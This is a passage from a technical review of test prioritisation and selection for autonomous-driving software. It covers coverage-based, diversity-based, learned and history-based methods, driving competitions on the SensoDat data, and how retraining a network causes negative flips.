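For example, if a recording of 1,000 frames shows a traffic light in 500 and a pedestrian in 50, the unscaled weights are 2 and 20. After scaling, a segment with only the light scores 0.09, one with only the pedestrian scores 0.91, and one with both scores 1. Rare features get more weight because common scenes probably appeared many times in the networks' training data. This is a weighted total rule, since a segment keeps its full score even after similar segments have run.

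Deng and colleagues evaluated STRaP on Apollo 5.0 with recordings from three maps in the SVL simulator. They made small random changes to the code of four modules: traffic light detection, obstacle detection, prediction and planning. For each module they altered nine files, one at a time. They counted a segment as revealing a fault if the module's output differed from the old output in more than 10% of frames. They needed this margin because up to 10% of frames could differ even when they repeated a run without changing anything.

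The reduction step removed between 34% and 77% of the replay time, depending on the map and module. The shortened recordings still revealed about 99% of the faults that the full ones did. The printed fault counts don't quite add up, but the discrepancies are too small to change that figure much. The table gives the averages for the different orders.

| Order | APFD | Segments run to find the first fault |
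|---|---|---|
| Most calls to the changed function | 0.44 | 3.41 |
| Chronological | 0.46 | 3.39 |
| Random | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| Most features present | 0.54 | 2.42 |
| Most features, weighted by rarity | 0.61 | 1.58 |

Because the segments have similar lengths, APFD is a fair score. Most of the gain over random order came from the rarity weights. APFD varied by module, from 0.66 for planning and traffic lights to only 0.53 for obstacle detection.

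These results are encouraging for coverage of situations but provide little evidence about faults in neural networks. Deng and colleagues could not alter Apollo's networks, which were in binary files, so they changed the C++ code that configures the networks or handles their inputs and outputs. A wrong constant in that code may spoil every output of a certain kind, whereas retraining can change a network's behaviour in scattered cases that no list of features would identify. The lists are also coarse. They record that a pedestrian is present but not how far away, so removing duplicates could discard the one dangerous encounter.

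The tests were also replays rather than closed-loop drives. A changed output counted as a fault even if it was an improvement or would not have caused a crash. The original recordings totalled just over four minutes, and Apollo 5.0 was already old at the time.

STRaP is best read as an early demonstration, and its approach has not become the standard task for later work on test ordering. The 2026 competition that Aryan and colleagues describe uses simulated road tests, which are naturally compared by road shape. The roads are empty, so a list of pedestrians and traffic lights would be of little use. Testing STRaP's idea properly would require closed-loop drives through traffic with two versions of a retrained network.

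### What control models in Simulink add

Coverage has a better record on the conventional control software that surrounds a network. Arrieta compared 11 ways of ordering tests for six systems modelled in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks and simulate it. The systems included a cruise controller, an electric brake and a set of car windows. Each had 31 to 498 blocks, 120 to 150 tests and 6 to 96 inserted faults.

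Six of the methods were "white-box", meaning that they used the model's internals. They applied the total and additional rules to three kinds of coverage, the simplest of which counts the outcomes of each decision that a test triggers. The other five were "black-box" and used only inputs and outputs. Two of these favoured tests that differed from those already chosen, and three looked for suspicious output signals. One of the three, instability, adds up how much a signal changes from each time step to the next. Steering values of 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 have an instability of 1.0, while 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 have an instability of 0.2.

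The best white-box method beat the best black-box method on four systems, lost on one and tied on one. The differences were small, and a perfect order would have improved on the best method's APFD by at most 1.9%. The total rule with decision coverage did best on three of the four largest systems, while additional rules did best on the two smallest. Arrieta suggests that running a faulty part once is often not enough to expose the fault, which is the weakness of the additional rule described above. The additional rules were also slower, taking roughly one to three minutes to order a suite, while the total rules took under half a second. Either would be fast enough for driving tests that last minutes each.

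This is good evidence for using coverage on a car's conventional controllers, which have decisions to cover and often run in a loop with a model of the physical world, as a simulated drive does. The evidence doesn't extend to a learned driving system as a whole, because all six systems were conventional and a feed-forward network has no comparable set of decisions to count. The black-box measures transfer more easily, since a tester can calculate the instability of a steering signal whether a formula or a network produced it. However, they need outputs from an earlier run, and nobody in this comparison tried them on a learned driver.

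## Ordering new tests by diversity and road shape

Coverage methods need a record of what each test ran last time, so they cannot rank a test that nobody has run. New tests are common in this field because road generators can produce hundreds overnight. But the tester already has the road for each new test. If similar tests fail alike, which is the second of the six premises, the tester can measure how much the roads differ and run tests with widely different roads first.

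Testers of ordinary software may measure the distance between two inputs by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Researchers who test control systems often compare signals recorded in simulation, but those exist only after a test has run, whereas a road's shape is available beforehand.

### Turning a road into numbers

SDC-Prioritizer, which Birchler and colleagues presented in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, describes each road with 16 numbers. Six describe the whole road: its length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, the total angle turned, and the numbers of left turns, right turns and straight segments. The other ten are the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the angles of the turns, and the same five statistics for their radii.

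Roads in the experiments were up to 3,318 metres long but had at most 18 left turns, so raw length would outweigh the other features. The tool therefore rescales every feature to z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the road's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. A road with a z of 2 for length is two standard deviations longer than average.

If two features measure nearly the same thing, the distance counts it twice. Birchler and colleagues checked for this overlap using principal component analysis, which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, ranked by how much of the variation between roads each captures. The first ten components captured 98%, so the tool keeps those and drops the other six. This probably changes the test order very little. The analysis only rotates the data, which leaves the distances unchanged, and dropping 2% of the variation barely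 alters them. The double counting therefore remains unless the tester also rescales the ten components.

The distance between two roads is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. The following example is simplified to three roads and two rescaled features.

| Road | Length (z) | Number of turns (z) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25 s |
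| R | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50 s |

P and Q are only 0.5 apart, while R is 2.5 from P and 2.0 from Q.

### Three ways to weigh distance against cost

The greedy version scores each road by its average distance to all the others, divided by its running time in seconds, and picks the road with the highest score. P goes first with 1.5/20 = 0.075. At each later step, the tool rescores the remaining roads using their average distance to only the roads already chosen. R then scores 2.5/50 = 0.05 and Q scores 0.5/25 = 0.02, so the order is P, R, Q. If R took 150 seconds, its score would fall to 0.017 and Q would go second.

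The single-objective version gives a score to a whole order and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the order with the highest score. Writing d for distance and cᵢ for the cost of the test in position i, the score is

d(t₁, t₂)/(2c₂) + d(t₂, t₃)/(3c₃) + … + d(tₙ₋₁, tₙ)/(n·cₙ)

Dividing by the position gives higher scores to orders that put low-cost, dissimilar tests early. But the formula leaves out the cost of the first test, so the highest-scoring order for the three roads is R, P, Q, which puts the road with the highest cost first. One misplaced road hardly matters among thousands. The formula also compares each road only with the one just before it, which is a more serious weakness. An order that keeps switching between two kinds of road scores well even though it soon repeats itself.

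The two-objective version keeps distance and cost apart. It tries to make the first of these sums large and the second small:

diversity = d(t₁, t₂)/2 + d(t₂, t₃)/3 + … + d(tₙ₋₁, tₙ)/n

cost = c₁/1 + c₂/2 + … + cₙ/n

The algorithm discards an order if another is at least as good on both sums and better on one. Three of the six possible orders of P, Q and R remain.

| Order | Diversity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
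| P, Q, R | 0.92 | 49.2 |
| Q, P, R | 1.08 | 51.7 |
| P, R, Q | 1.92 | 53.3 |

From the remaining orders, the tool picks the one closest to an imaginary order that has the best value for each sum. The order that the single-objective version ranked first, R, P, Q, is eliminated because P, R, Q is better on both diversity and cost.

The cost sum is always smallest when tests run in order of increasing cost. That order is therefore one end of the range that the two-objective version searches.

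### How much of the gain comes from cost

Birchler and colleagues tested the three versions on suites for two drivers. Driver.AI is the rule-based planner, and BeamNG.AI comes with the BeamNG simulator and has a setting for how much risk it takes. A test failed if the car went more than two metres from the centre of its lane.

| Suite | Tests | Failing tests | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
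| BeamNG.AI, risk setting 1 | 1,178 | 312 (26%) | 16 h |
| BeamNG.AI, risk setting 1.5 | 5,638 | 2,543 (45%) | 28 h |
| Driver.AI | 5,630 | 1,045 (19%) | 106 h |

Averaged over the three suites, APFDc was 49.9% for random orders, 76.5% for the single-objective version and 79.5% for the greedy one. The two-objective version scored about 3 points higher than the greedy version and had the highest score on every suite, but it took about ten minutes longer to compute.

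The gain is easier to picture as the number of failing tests that each order reached in the first 20% of the running time.

| Order | BeamNG.AI, risk setting 1 | Driver.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87 | 225 |
| Single-objective | 176 | 719 |
| Greedy | 203 | 760 |
| Two-objective | 234 | 845 |

On the first suite, the two-objective order found 75% of all failing tests in a fifth of the time. The printed counts for the middle suite are 469 for the two-objective order and 154 for random order. These cannot describe the whole suite, because a random order should find about a fifth of the 2,543 failing tests in a fifth of the time, or roughly 509.

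The method does surprisingly well for one with no information about verdicts. Diversity may help by running unusual roads earlier, since some of them are also difficult. But when Birchler and colleagues examined the orders kept by the two-objective search, those with the most diversity and the highest cost had the lowest APFDc, and the best ones balanced the two. So cost must account for a good part of the gain. The size of that part is unknown because they compared the tool only with random orders and their own greedy method, not with cheapest-first.

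A test's running time can also indicate whether the car failed. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (Güllü, Shah and Pfahl, 2025) describes a BeamNG set-up that ends the simulation as soon as the car leaves its lane, which makes failing drives shorter. If the running time is estimated from an earlier run of the same driver on the same road, an unusually short time suggests that the car failed. It is unclear how much this helped SDC-Prioritizer, because its simulations could log several lane departures in one drive. A new test has no earlier running time, so the tester would have to estimate it from the length of the road.

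Birchler and colleagues ran 50 tests ten times each to check that past running times are a reliable guide, and the times varied by about 1%. They did not use these repeats to check whether the verdicts varied too.

### Predicting which roads will fail

Diversity methods treat every unfamiliar road as equally promising. If the tester already has verdicts for some roads, a program can learn from them which shapes tend to cause failures. SDC-Scissor, a tool from the same group, generates roads, runs some of them, and trains a classifier on their features and verdicts so that it can skip roads that look safe.

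The most consistent classifier was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results to get s, and converts this to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Birchler and colleagues report that its accuracy was 70%. Its precision was 65%, meaning that 65% of the roads it labelled unsafe made the car fail. Its recall was 80%, meaning that it identified 80% of the roads on which the car failed.

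The missing 20% matter because the tester never runs them. Sorting roads by predicted probability would avoid this problem, since it would put the misjudged roads late in the order instead of dropping them.

In one comparison, 80% of the tests selected by logistic regression failed, compared with 60% when taking the longest roads and 42.6% when choosing at random. For two other classifiers, the figure was 40%. The classifiers' results are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each selection contained only about ten tests.

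In a larger experiment, each method had six hours to generate and run new roads with BeamNG.AI. Without a classifier, the simulator ran 472 roads and found 195 failures. With a classifier trained beforehand on thousands of roads, it ran 405 and found 265. Another classifier started with only 60 roads and was retrained as verdicts came in. With it, the simulator ran 378 roads and found 256 failures, so a team doesn't need a large archive of old tests to begin.

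The prediction works much better for some drivers than for others. For BeamNG.AI at a risk setting of 1.5, logistic regression had a precision of 78% on roads held back from training, compared with a failure rate of 45% across all roads in the data. For Driver.AI, precision was only 23% and the failure rate was 19%, so choosing roads at random would have been nearly as good. Birchler and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to predict for cautious drivers, which is a drawback because a system close to release ought to be cautious.

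The best scores in this research can be misleading for a related reason. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and a high F1 is easy to get when nearly every test fails. *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Ganz and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 of up to 96% for SDC-Scissor. At a risk setting of 2, BeamNG.AI failed on 96% of its roads, so a program that labelled every road unsafe would have an F1 of 98%.

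Birchler and colleagues also trained classifiers on one driver's test results and tested them on the other's, using the same set of roads for both drivers. On BeamNG.AI's tests, classifiers trained on BeamNG.AI had an average accuracy of 67.9%, but those trained on Driver.AI reached only 41%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. On Driver.AI's tests, accuracy fell only from 49.1% for classifiers trained on Driver.AI to 47.8% for those trained on BeamNG.AI. Despite the small drop, this transfer was not successful, because labelling every road safe would have been right for 81% of Driver.AI's tests.

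Retraining a driving network also changes how it drives. Two versions of one network will usually be more alike than BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI, so a predictor may lose less accuracy when it is applied from one version to the next. The experiments did not measure that loss because neither driver had an earlier version.

### SensoDat and its driver

The 2026 competition's pool of 32,580 recorded tests is *SensoDat*, a public collection (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024). The drives took place in BeamNG.tech, the research edition of the simulator. Three generators produced the roads by searching for ones that make a car leave its lane. The car passed 19,926 tests and failed 12,654.

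The 39% failure rate depends partly on the oracle's tolerance for how much of the car may leave the lane. Birchler and colleagues chose 0.5, or half the car, to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures. That mix suits machine learning, but a developer might want a much stricter oracle.

Both competitions on ordering and selecting road tests take their verdicts from SensoDat, so it matters which system was driving. The organisers say they want to advance vision-based navigation, but the driving system had no vision. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, identify it as the lane-keeping agent that comes with BeamNG.tech, and point out that it has access to the road layout and so avoids problems common to vision-based systems. This agent is again BeamNG.AI. Güllü and colleagues report that,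 for the 2025 competition, its risk setting was 1.5 and its top speed was 120 km/h.

The verdicts in both competitions therefore come from a planner with an adjustable risk setting, and none of the failures came from a neural network misreading a camera image. The planner fails mainly by taking bends too fast, and the risk setting largely determines how often that happens.

### The 2025 selection competition

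In the first competition, tools had to pick tests that would fail. SensoDat's drives come in 36 collections. In each, the tools could learn from 80% of the tests and had to choose from the remaining 20%. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with random selection.

ITS4SDC, the tool that Güllü and colleagues describe, won. On average, 80% of the tests it selected failed, compared with 38% for random selection, and it used 58% less simulation time per failing test.

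Güllü and colleagues had first tried summary features like those in SDC-Scissor. Passing and failing roads seemed to differ on these features in a small set, but the difference faded as the set grew to 10,000 roads. The order of the bends turned out to matter, and a count of turns or an average angle doesn't capture it. A sharp bend at the start of a road is harmless because the car is still slow, while a gentler bend after a long straight can send it off the road. Two bends in a row may be safe because the first one slows the car down.

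ITS4SDC therefore treats a road as a sequence. It divides the road into 196 short segments and records each segment's length and its change in direction from the previous one. A long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that carries information along a sequence, processes the segments forwards and then backwards. The backward pass helps because the driving system adjusts its speed to bends that are still ahead. The network then estimates the probability that the car will pass the test.

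The competition did not measure what share of the failing tests each tool found, but its averages allow a rough estimate. The tools chose from about 180 tests per collection, about 70 of which failed. ITS4SDC picked 68 tests and found about 55 of the 70 failures. Another entrant, DRVN, had a similar precision of 74% but picked only 14 tests, so it found about ten. A team that wants to find a few failures quickly could use either tool, but a team that runs only the tests DRVN picks would miss most failures.

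ITS4SDC spent only 0.3 seconds on the supplied training data, about as long as the random selector, so it must have relied on earlier training. Güllü and colleagues had trained it on roads from one of SensoDat's three generators. Its success on roads from the other two suggests that it had learned something general about how BeamNG.AI drives. However, SensoDat was already public, so any entrant could have seen the test roads.

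### The 2026 prioritisation competition

In 2026, the competition changed from selecting tests to ordering them. Aryan and colleagues randomly mixed tests from all the collections into suites of 10 to 200. The only entry, ITEP4SDC, had a mean APFD of 0.79, against 0.50 for random orders, and a mean APFDc of 0.83, against 0.52.

ITEP4SDC's APFD of 0.79 is close to the highest possible score. Every failing test counted as a fault, so a perfect order would run all the failing tests first and score 1 − m/(2n), where m is the number of failing tests and n is the number of all tests. With SensoDat's failure rate of 39%, that score is 0.81. ITEP4SDC therefore achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over a random order. It reached its first failing test after 55 seconds on average, about the length of one drive, so the first test in its order usually failed.

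But ITEP4SDC ordered only 5,941 suites and failed to return an order for the other 35,659, so its averages cover one suite in seven. Aryan and colleagues had not found the cause of the crashes. The averages would be too high if the method tended to crash on difficult suites, but they would still be a fair guide to how well it can order roads if the crashes depended on something unrelated to difficulty, such as the number of tests in a suite. Either way, a team could not use it for nightly testing in this state.

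### Which roads make this driver fail

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used SensoDat to find which features separate failing tests from passing ones. Their method, instance space analysis, places each test on a two-dimensional map. It searches for a small set of features and a projection that puts failing and passing tests in different areas and makes each feature rise steadily across the map. They started with 19 road features and 181 features of the vehicle's behaviour, and kept five of each.

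The road features were length, the largest and smallest turn angles, the standard deviation of the angles, and the area enclosed by the bends. The vehicle features were three measures of steering, the activity of the electronic stability control, and the highest altitude the car reached. Altitude readings change even on flat roads because a car leans when it takes a bend fast, and the sensor registers the change in height.

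The roads that caused failures typically had long straights followed by sharp bends. Güllü and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own simulations. This agreement is reassuring, although both groups tested the same driver.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.889 with the five road features, 0.783 with the five vehicle features, and 0.936 with all ten. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present the combined result as a way to predict outcomes without running tests. Only the 0.889 is relevant to a new test, because vehicle features such as how hard the car steers are unknown until it has driven the road. They also warn that the predictors would need retraining after a change of driver or simulator.

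Even 0.889 is far above what SDC-Scissor achieved with similar features. Birchler and colleagues tried more than 700 combinations of classifier settings and could not get the average F1 above 60%, which they took as a limit on what road features can predict. The newer result, from a sample of 6,122 drives, half of them failures, shows that the limit depends on the data. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say they included every failing test, but their sample has 3,061 failures and SensoDat has more than four times as many, so it is unclear how they chose the sample.

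The strongest correlation they found with failure was for road length, at −0.71 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so shorter roads failed much more often. Roads with more left turns also failed less often, probably because a winding road keeps the car slow. The road-length result contradicts the expectation that a longer road gives a car more chances to fail. It also contradicts the SDC-Scissor experiment, in which picking the longest roads found more failures than picking at random.

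If shorter roads fail more often and also take less time to drive, running the quickest tests first should do very well on SensoDat. The 2026 competition compared ITEP4SDC only with random orders, so a program that just sorts roads by length may achieve some of the same lead. Adding that baseline to the next edition would take very little work, since the running times are already recorded.

### Roads that look different to a camera

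Road shape is a natural measure for BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI because they plan from the road's geometry. Shape still matters for a network that steers by camera, since taking a bend too fast is dangerous for any driving system. But such a network can also fail because of faded lane markings, low sun or the shadow of a bridge. In the DeepXplore experiments, a slightly darker image was enough to cause a failure.

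None of SDC-Prioritizer's 16 features would capture that difference. If a suite contained the same road at noon and at dusk, the distance between the two tests would be zero and the tool would treat the second as a duplicate. A tester could add features for light, weather and traffic, but would then have to decide how much weight to give dusk relative to an extra bend. Rescaling doesn't provide these weights, because it gives every feature the same spread whether or not the network is sensitive to it. The right weights depend on which conditions are difficult for the network, so the tester would have to learn them from that network's failures.

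## Change and failure history: what the last version says about the next

Developers usually update a driving system in parts, by editing the planner, retraining a network or changing a setting, and then rerun the tests. Testers of ordinary software use what they know about the old version to rerun only the tests that reach edited code, or to run the tests that failed recently first. Both practices depend on the third premise, that most of a program stays the same from one version to the next. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once, which makes that premise much harder to apply.

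### Rerunning only the tests that an edit can affect

A selection method is safe if it picks every test in the existing suite that can reveal a fault in the modified program. Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, described such a method and proved that it is safe under certain conditions. It has four steps:

1. Draw the old program as a control-flow graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each step the program can take from one statement to another.
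2. Run every test on the old program and record which arrows it follows.
3. After the edit, draw the graph of the new program and walk through both graphs together from the start.
4. Wherever the next statements differ, select every test that followed that arrow in the old program, and go no further along that path.

One of their examples is a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a programmer adds a statement to the error branch and accidentally deletes a statement from the loop that handles valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests but skips the first, because that test reaches neither edit.

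The proof needs three conditions:

- Every test is still valid, meaning that its input and expected result still fit the program's specification.
- Every test finished and gave the correct result on the old version.
- The tester runs the new version under conditions equivalent to those for the old one, so that the edit is the only difference. Rothermel and Harrold call this controlled regression testing.

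Under these conditions, a test that runs the same statements in the same order on both versions must produce the same output. That output was correct before, so the test cannot reveal a fault. The method also treats variable declarations as statements, because reducing the precision of a stored number can make a program fail even if the lines that use it don't change.

In the four-test suite from the coverage example, an edit to the overtaking code would select only the long city route, and one to the traffic-light code would select both city routes. But all four tests run the lane-keeping code, so an edit there would select the whole suite, and selection would save nothing.

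The number of tests that safe selection leaves out falls quickly as changes accumulate. In *A History-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Regression Testing in Resource Constrained Environments*, Kim and Porter (2002) applied safe selection to eight C programs, one change at a time, and it kept about 60% of the tests on average. In one of their earlier studies, it kept almost all the tests after as few as three changes. If there are too many selected tests to run, the tester has to drop some and loses the guarantee that safe selection provides.

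Simulated drives also break the second and third conditions. Driving suites often contain many tests that the old version failed, and these can fail again whether or not they run edited code. Repeats of the same drive can differ, so a verdict may change by chance. Safe selection can still show which drives an edit could affect, but it no longer guarantees that the skipped drives would pass.

### Starting with recent failures

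Kim and Porter proposed scoring each test by its own record. After round k of testing, the score is

P₀ = h₁

Pₖ = α × hₖ + (1 − α) × Pₖ₋₁

To favour tests that have revealed faults, the tester sets hₖ to 1 if the test revealed a fault in round k and to 0 if it passed. The constant α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old results lose influence. The tester then divides each score by the sum of all scores and uses the result as the probability of picking that test next.

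| Test | Rounds 1 to 4 | Score with α = 0.8 | Score with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail, fail, pass, pass | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B | pass, pass, pass, fail | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | pass, pass, pass, pass | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.8, test B has a 95% chance of running first because it failed in the latest round. With α = 0.2, test A has a 76% chance because it failed twice, although both failures are old. Test C scores zero either way, so it would never run, even if the next version broke what it checks.

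Kim and Porter did not try this failure-based version. Their experiment recorded only when each test had last run, and ran the tests that had waited longest first. With time for 5% of the suite in each round, this rotation took 7.4 rounds on average to find a newly introduced fault, compared with 8.7 for random choice and 6.5 for random choice among the tests that safe selection had picked. But both random methods sometimes left a fault undiscovered after 50 rounds, while the rotation found every fault before then.

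Rotation is therefore a useful supplement for driving tests. If testers reserved part of each night for the drives that have gone longest without being run, they would eventually run every drive, including long ones and those with a failure score of zero.

Later work on ordinary software gives better support for ordering tests by recent failures. The best of the 59 methods that Cheng and colleagues compared favoured quick tests that had failed recently. *Test Prioritization in Continuous Integration Environments* (2018) reports that such methods can work without a large record, and that diversity can be used instead when a project has no history.

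### Learning which records matter

In Kim and Porter's formula, the tester has to choose α. Spieker, Gotlieb and colleagues (2017) introduced RETECS in *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration*. RETECS instead learns how to weigh past results during testing. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward.

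A small neural network assigns each test a priority based on the test's approximate running time, the time of its last run and its last four results. The tester runs the tests in order of priority until time runs out. The network then receives a reward of 1 for each test that failed and 0 for each that passed. It gets no feedback on tests that were not run, because their results are unknown.

Spieker and colleagues replayed records from three sources. The first two come from ABB, which makes industrial robots.

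| Data set | Tests | Rounds | Recorded results | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint Control (ABB) | 114 | 312 | 25,594 | 19.36% |
| IOF/ROL (ABB) | 2,086 | 320 | 30,319 | 28.43% |
| Google | 5,555 | 336 | 1,260,617 | 0.25% |

Each round allowed half the time needed to run the full suite. On Paint Control, RETECS needed about 60 rounds to do as well as or better than simple rules, one of which ran recently failed tests first. It took longer to catch up on IOF/ROL, but on Google's data it roughly matched the rules from early on. A longer history didn't necessarily help, because the network had more to learn and some of the older results no longer mattered.

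*Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) tested RETECS on a new set of records from financial software. RETECS took about 90 code changes to match the simple rules. Its score on a version of APFD that also penalises missed failures started at 0.2 and later rose above 0.6.

Sixty rounds take two months if a team tests every night, but more than a year if it tests once after each weekly retraining. On the weekly schedule, the driving network would change about 60 times while RETECS was still learning from its failures. Running recently failed tests first needs no learning period, so it is the better starting point.

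Unlike RETECS, the system described in Facebook's *Predictive test selection* uses information about the code. Engineers trained a model on a large set of past code changes and test outcomes to estimate which tests a new change might break, and the system ran only those. In production, this halved the machine cost of testing code changes. Developers still learned of more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure can be higher because a faulty change may break several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it.

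*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) also models the relationship between tests and modified files, which can reveal dependencies that are not obvious from the code. For example, if edits to a file have often broken the junction tests, that is a reason to run those tests early the next time the file changes. This works because different changes touch different files, but retraining replaces the same weights file every time, so the file's name doesn't help choose which drives to run.

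### A change that reaches every test

Change-based selection can also work with whole files, which is simpler than comparing statements. *What helped, and what did not?* (2021), a comparison of ways to reduce testing costs, includes a technique that skips a test if none of the files the test depends on has changed. Every test of a neural network driver loads the network's weights, so this rule selects the whole suite after retraining. Safe selection would do the same if it treated the weights as part of the program. Retraining only the last few layers doesn't reduce the number of tests selected, because every output still passes through those layers.

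The same comparison includes a technique that skips all tests when a change affects only files it classes as safe, such as configuration or documentation. This could be dangerous for driving software, because if the technique classed a weights file as configuration, a retrained network could go into use untested.

No old result is certain to hold after retraining. But the new network may have started from the old weights or learned from mostly the same data, so it may behave as before on most inputs. How useful the old results are depends on how often it behaves differently.

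### Counting what a new model breaks

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The two are related to accuracy, the share of inputs that a model handles correctly:

change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

Suppose the old network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the new one classifies 910. Accuracy rises by one percentage point whether the new network corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 91 and made 81 new ones.

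The second case is what a tester should expect if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated. The new network gets 9% of images wrong, so it would fail on about 81 of the 900 images that the old one got right. If the actual number of these negative flips is far below 81, the networks mostly fail on the same images, and the old results predict the new ones well. If it is close to 81, the old results are nearly useless for predicting where the new network will fail.

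*RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) reports measured rates of negative flips for models that classify rows in a table, such as bank customers or hospital patients. On average, updates caused negative flips on 3.6% of inputs in a bank-marketing data set and 14.0% in a credit-card default data set. These rates don't show how many negative flips routine retraining causes, because the researchers chose updates that would cause a moderate number. In trial runs, smaller changes had often produced too few to study.

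A flip rate for single inputs also does not translate directly into a rate for drives. Even a short drive can contain more than a thousand images, so a flip rate of 1% would affect ten or more of them. Those flips might not change how the car drives, or they might make it fail to detect a pedestrian at a crucial moment.

Looking for negative flips also changes which tests should run first. A scenario that failed on the old version cannot be a negative flip, so an order that starts with recent failures delays every test that could be one. In ordinary software, where most tests pass, a test that failed recently has often passed again since, so it can reveal a new break. In a driving suite where a fifth or more of the scenarios fail on every version, such an order would mainly confirm known weaknesses, which helps in judging whether the new network is safe but is less useful for finding what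 retraining has broken.

To find new failures, a team could start with scenarios that the old version only just passed, such as those where the car came within a few centimetres of leaving its lane. A small change in behaviour could make the new version fail them. The team would need to store the measurements from each drive as well as whether it passed.

### Ranking inputs by how differently two models respond

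RiskBlend, Srinivasan and Raphael's method, is for cases where running a model is cheap but checking its answer is expensive. In their example, a hospital retrains a model that predicts readmission to intensive care, and a physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction. The method runs both versions of the model on every input and combines four signals:

- History risk is higher if the input resembles known negative flips, which the tester finds by running both models on a separate set with known answers.
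- Prediction shift is the difference between the probabilities that the two models predict.
- Boundary shift is higher if the prediction crosses the 50% threshold between "no" and "yes", or moves while close to it.
- Neighbourhood change measures how much the most similar training examples differ between the old and new training sets.

For example, a change in predicted probability from 45% to 55% is only 10 points but changes the answer from "no" to "yes". A change from 70% to 95% is larger but leaves the answer the same, so the input cannot be a negative flip. RiskBlend weights each signal by how well it orders the inputs with known answers.

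Srinivasan and Raphael tested the method on four data sets with five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update. It had the highest APFD in all 80 combinations. Its average APFD for each data set ranged from 0.860 to 0.956, and its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.003 to 0.317 across the combinations.

However, the comparison was easier than it looks, because all the competing methods except random order ranked inputs using only the new model. When there are only two possible answers, every negative flip is an input on which the old and new models disagree, so an obvious baseline is to check the disagreements first, in random order. If positive flips were as common as negative ones, this baseline would score about 0.964 on the bank-marketing data and 0.860 on the credit-card data, compared with RiskBlend's 0.956 and 0.860.

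Srinivasan and Raphael did not include that baseline or report the number of positive flips, so the true comparison is unknown. But their tests of the four signals also suggest that most of the benefit comes from comparing the old and new answers. Leaving out boundary shift lowered the average APFD by 0.033 to 0.075, depending on the data set. Leaving out history risk lowered it by at most 0.023, and leaving out either of the other two signals raised it slightly.

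RiskBlend cannot order simulated drives directly, because it needs the new model's response to every input, and getting that response for a drive means running the simulation the tester is trying to limit. A team could instead store the camera images from earlier drives, run the old and new networks on them, and first simulate the drives where the steering or braking commands differ most. Choosing the order this way requires no new rendering or physics simulation.

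It would be only a rough screening, because a network that steers differently would soon see different images. Small differences in steering might also cancel out, or add up until the car leaves its lane. Srinivasan and Raphael tested only tabular data and left images to future work, so this use of their idea still needs testing.

### The same model with a different test set-up

Verdicts can also change when the model stays the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied learned world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, in which, for example, an object passes through a solid barrier. The model passes if it rates the possible video as more plausible.

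Huo and colleagues ran each test in four configurations, which differed in how many video frames the model used at a time. They compared versions by the number of configurations in which each test passed, from zero to four, and treated a 2–2 split as inconclusive. A test gets the same verdict every time it runs in a given configuration, so the differences between configurations are not flakiness.

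They looked at two revisions of the test harness, the code that feeds videos to the model and turns its output into a score. The model was Meta's V-JEPA 2, and its weights did not change. The first revision fixed a fault that had mixed meaningless zeros into the scores. The second deliberately changed how the harness combined the model's predictions.

| Harness revision | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tests that got worse | Tests that got better |
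|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed | 48.3% | 48.5% | 5 | 6 |
| Scoring changed | 48.5% | 51.1% | 114 | 100 |

Accuracy rose in both revisions, but in the second, the number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy still rose in that revision because more tests became inconclusive, and the calculation leaves those out. Comparing majority verdicts test by test would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, such as those that went from passing in four configurations to passing in three.

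The size of the effect may be unusual. A model would achieve an accuracy near 50% by guessing, and near-random verdicts probably change more easily than those of a competent model. Huo and colleagues also chose both revisions after seeing their effects. Still, the results show that changing the test equipment can alter many verdicts while barely affecting the average.

The driving equivalent of their four configurations would be to run each scenario with, say, four slightly different starting speeds. That would show whether a pass is robust, but it would quadruple the number of simulation runs. A team with a fixed budget could reserve it for a small set of important scenarios.

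### What a driving team can still use

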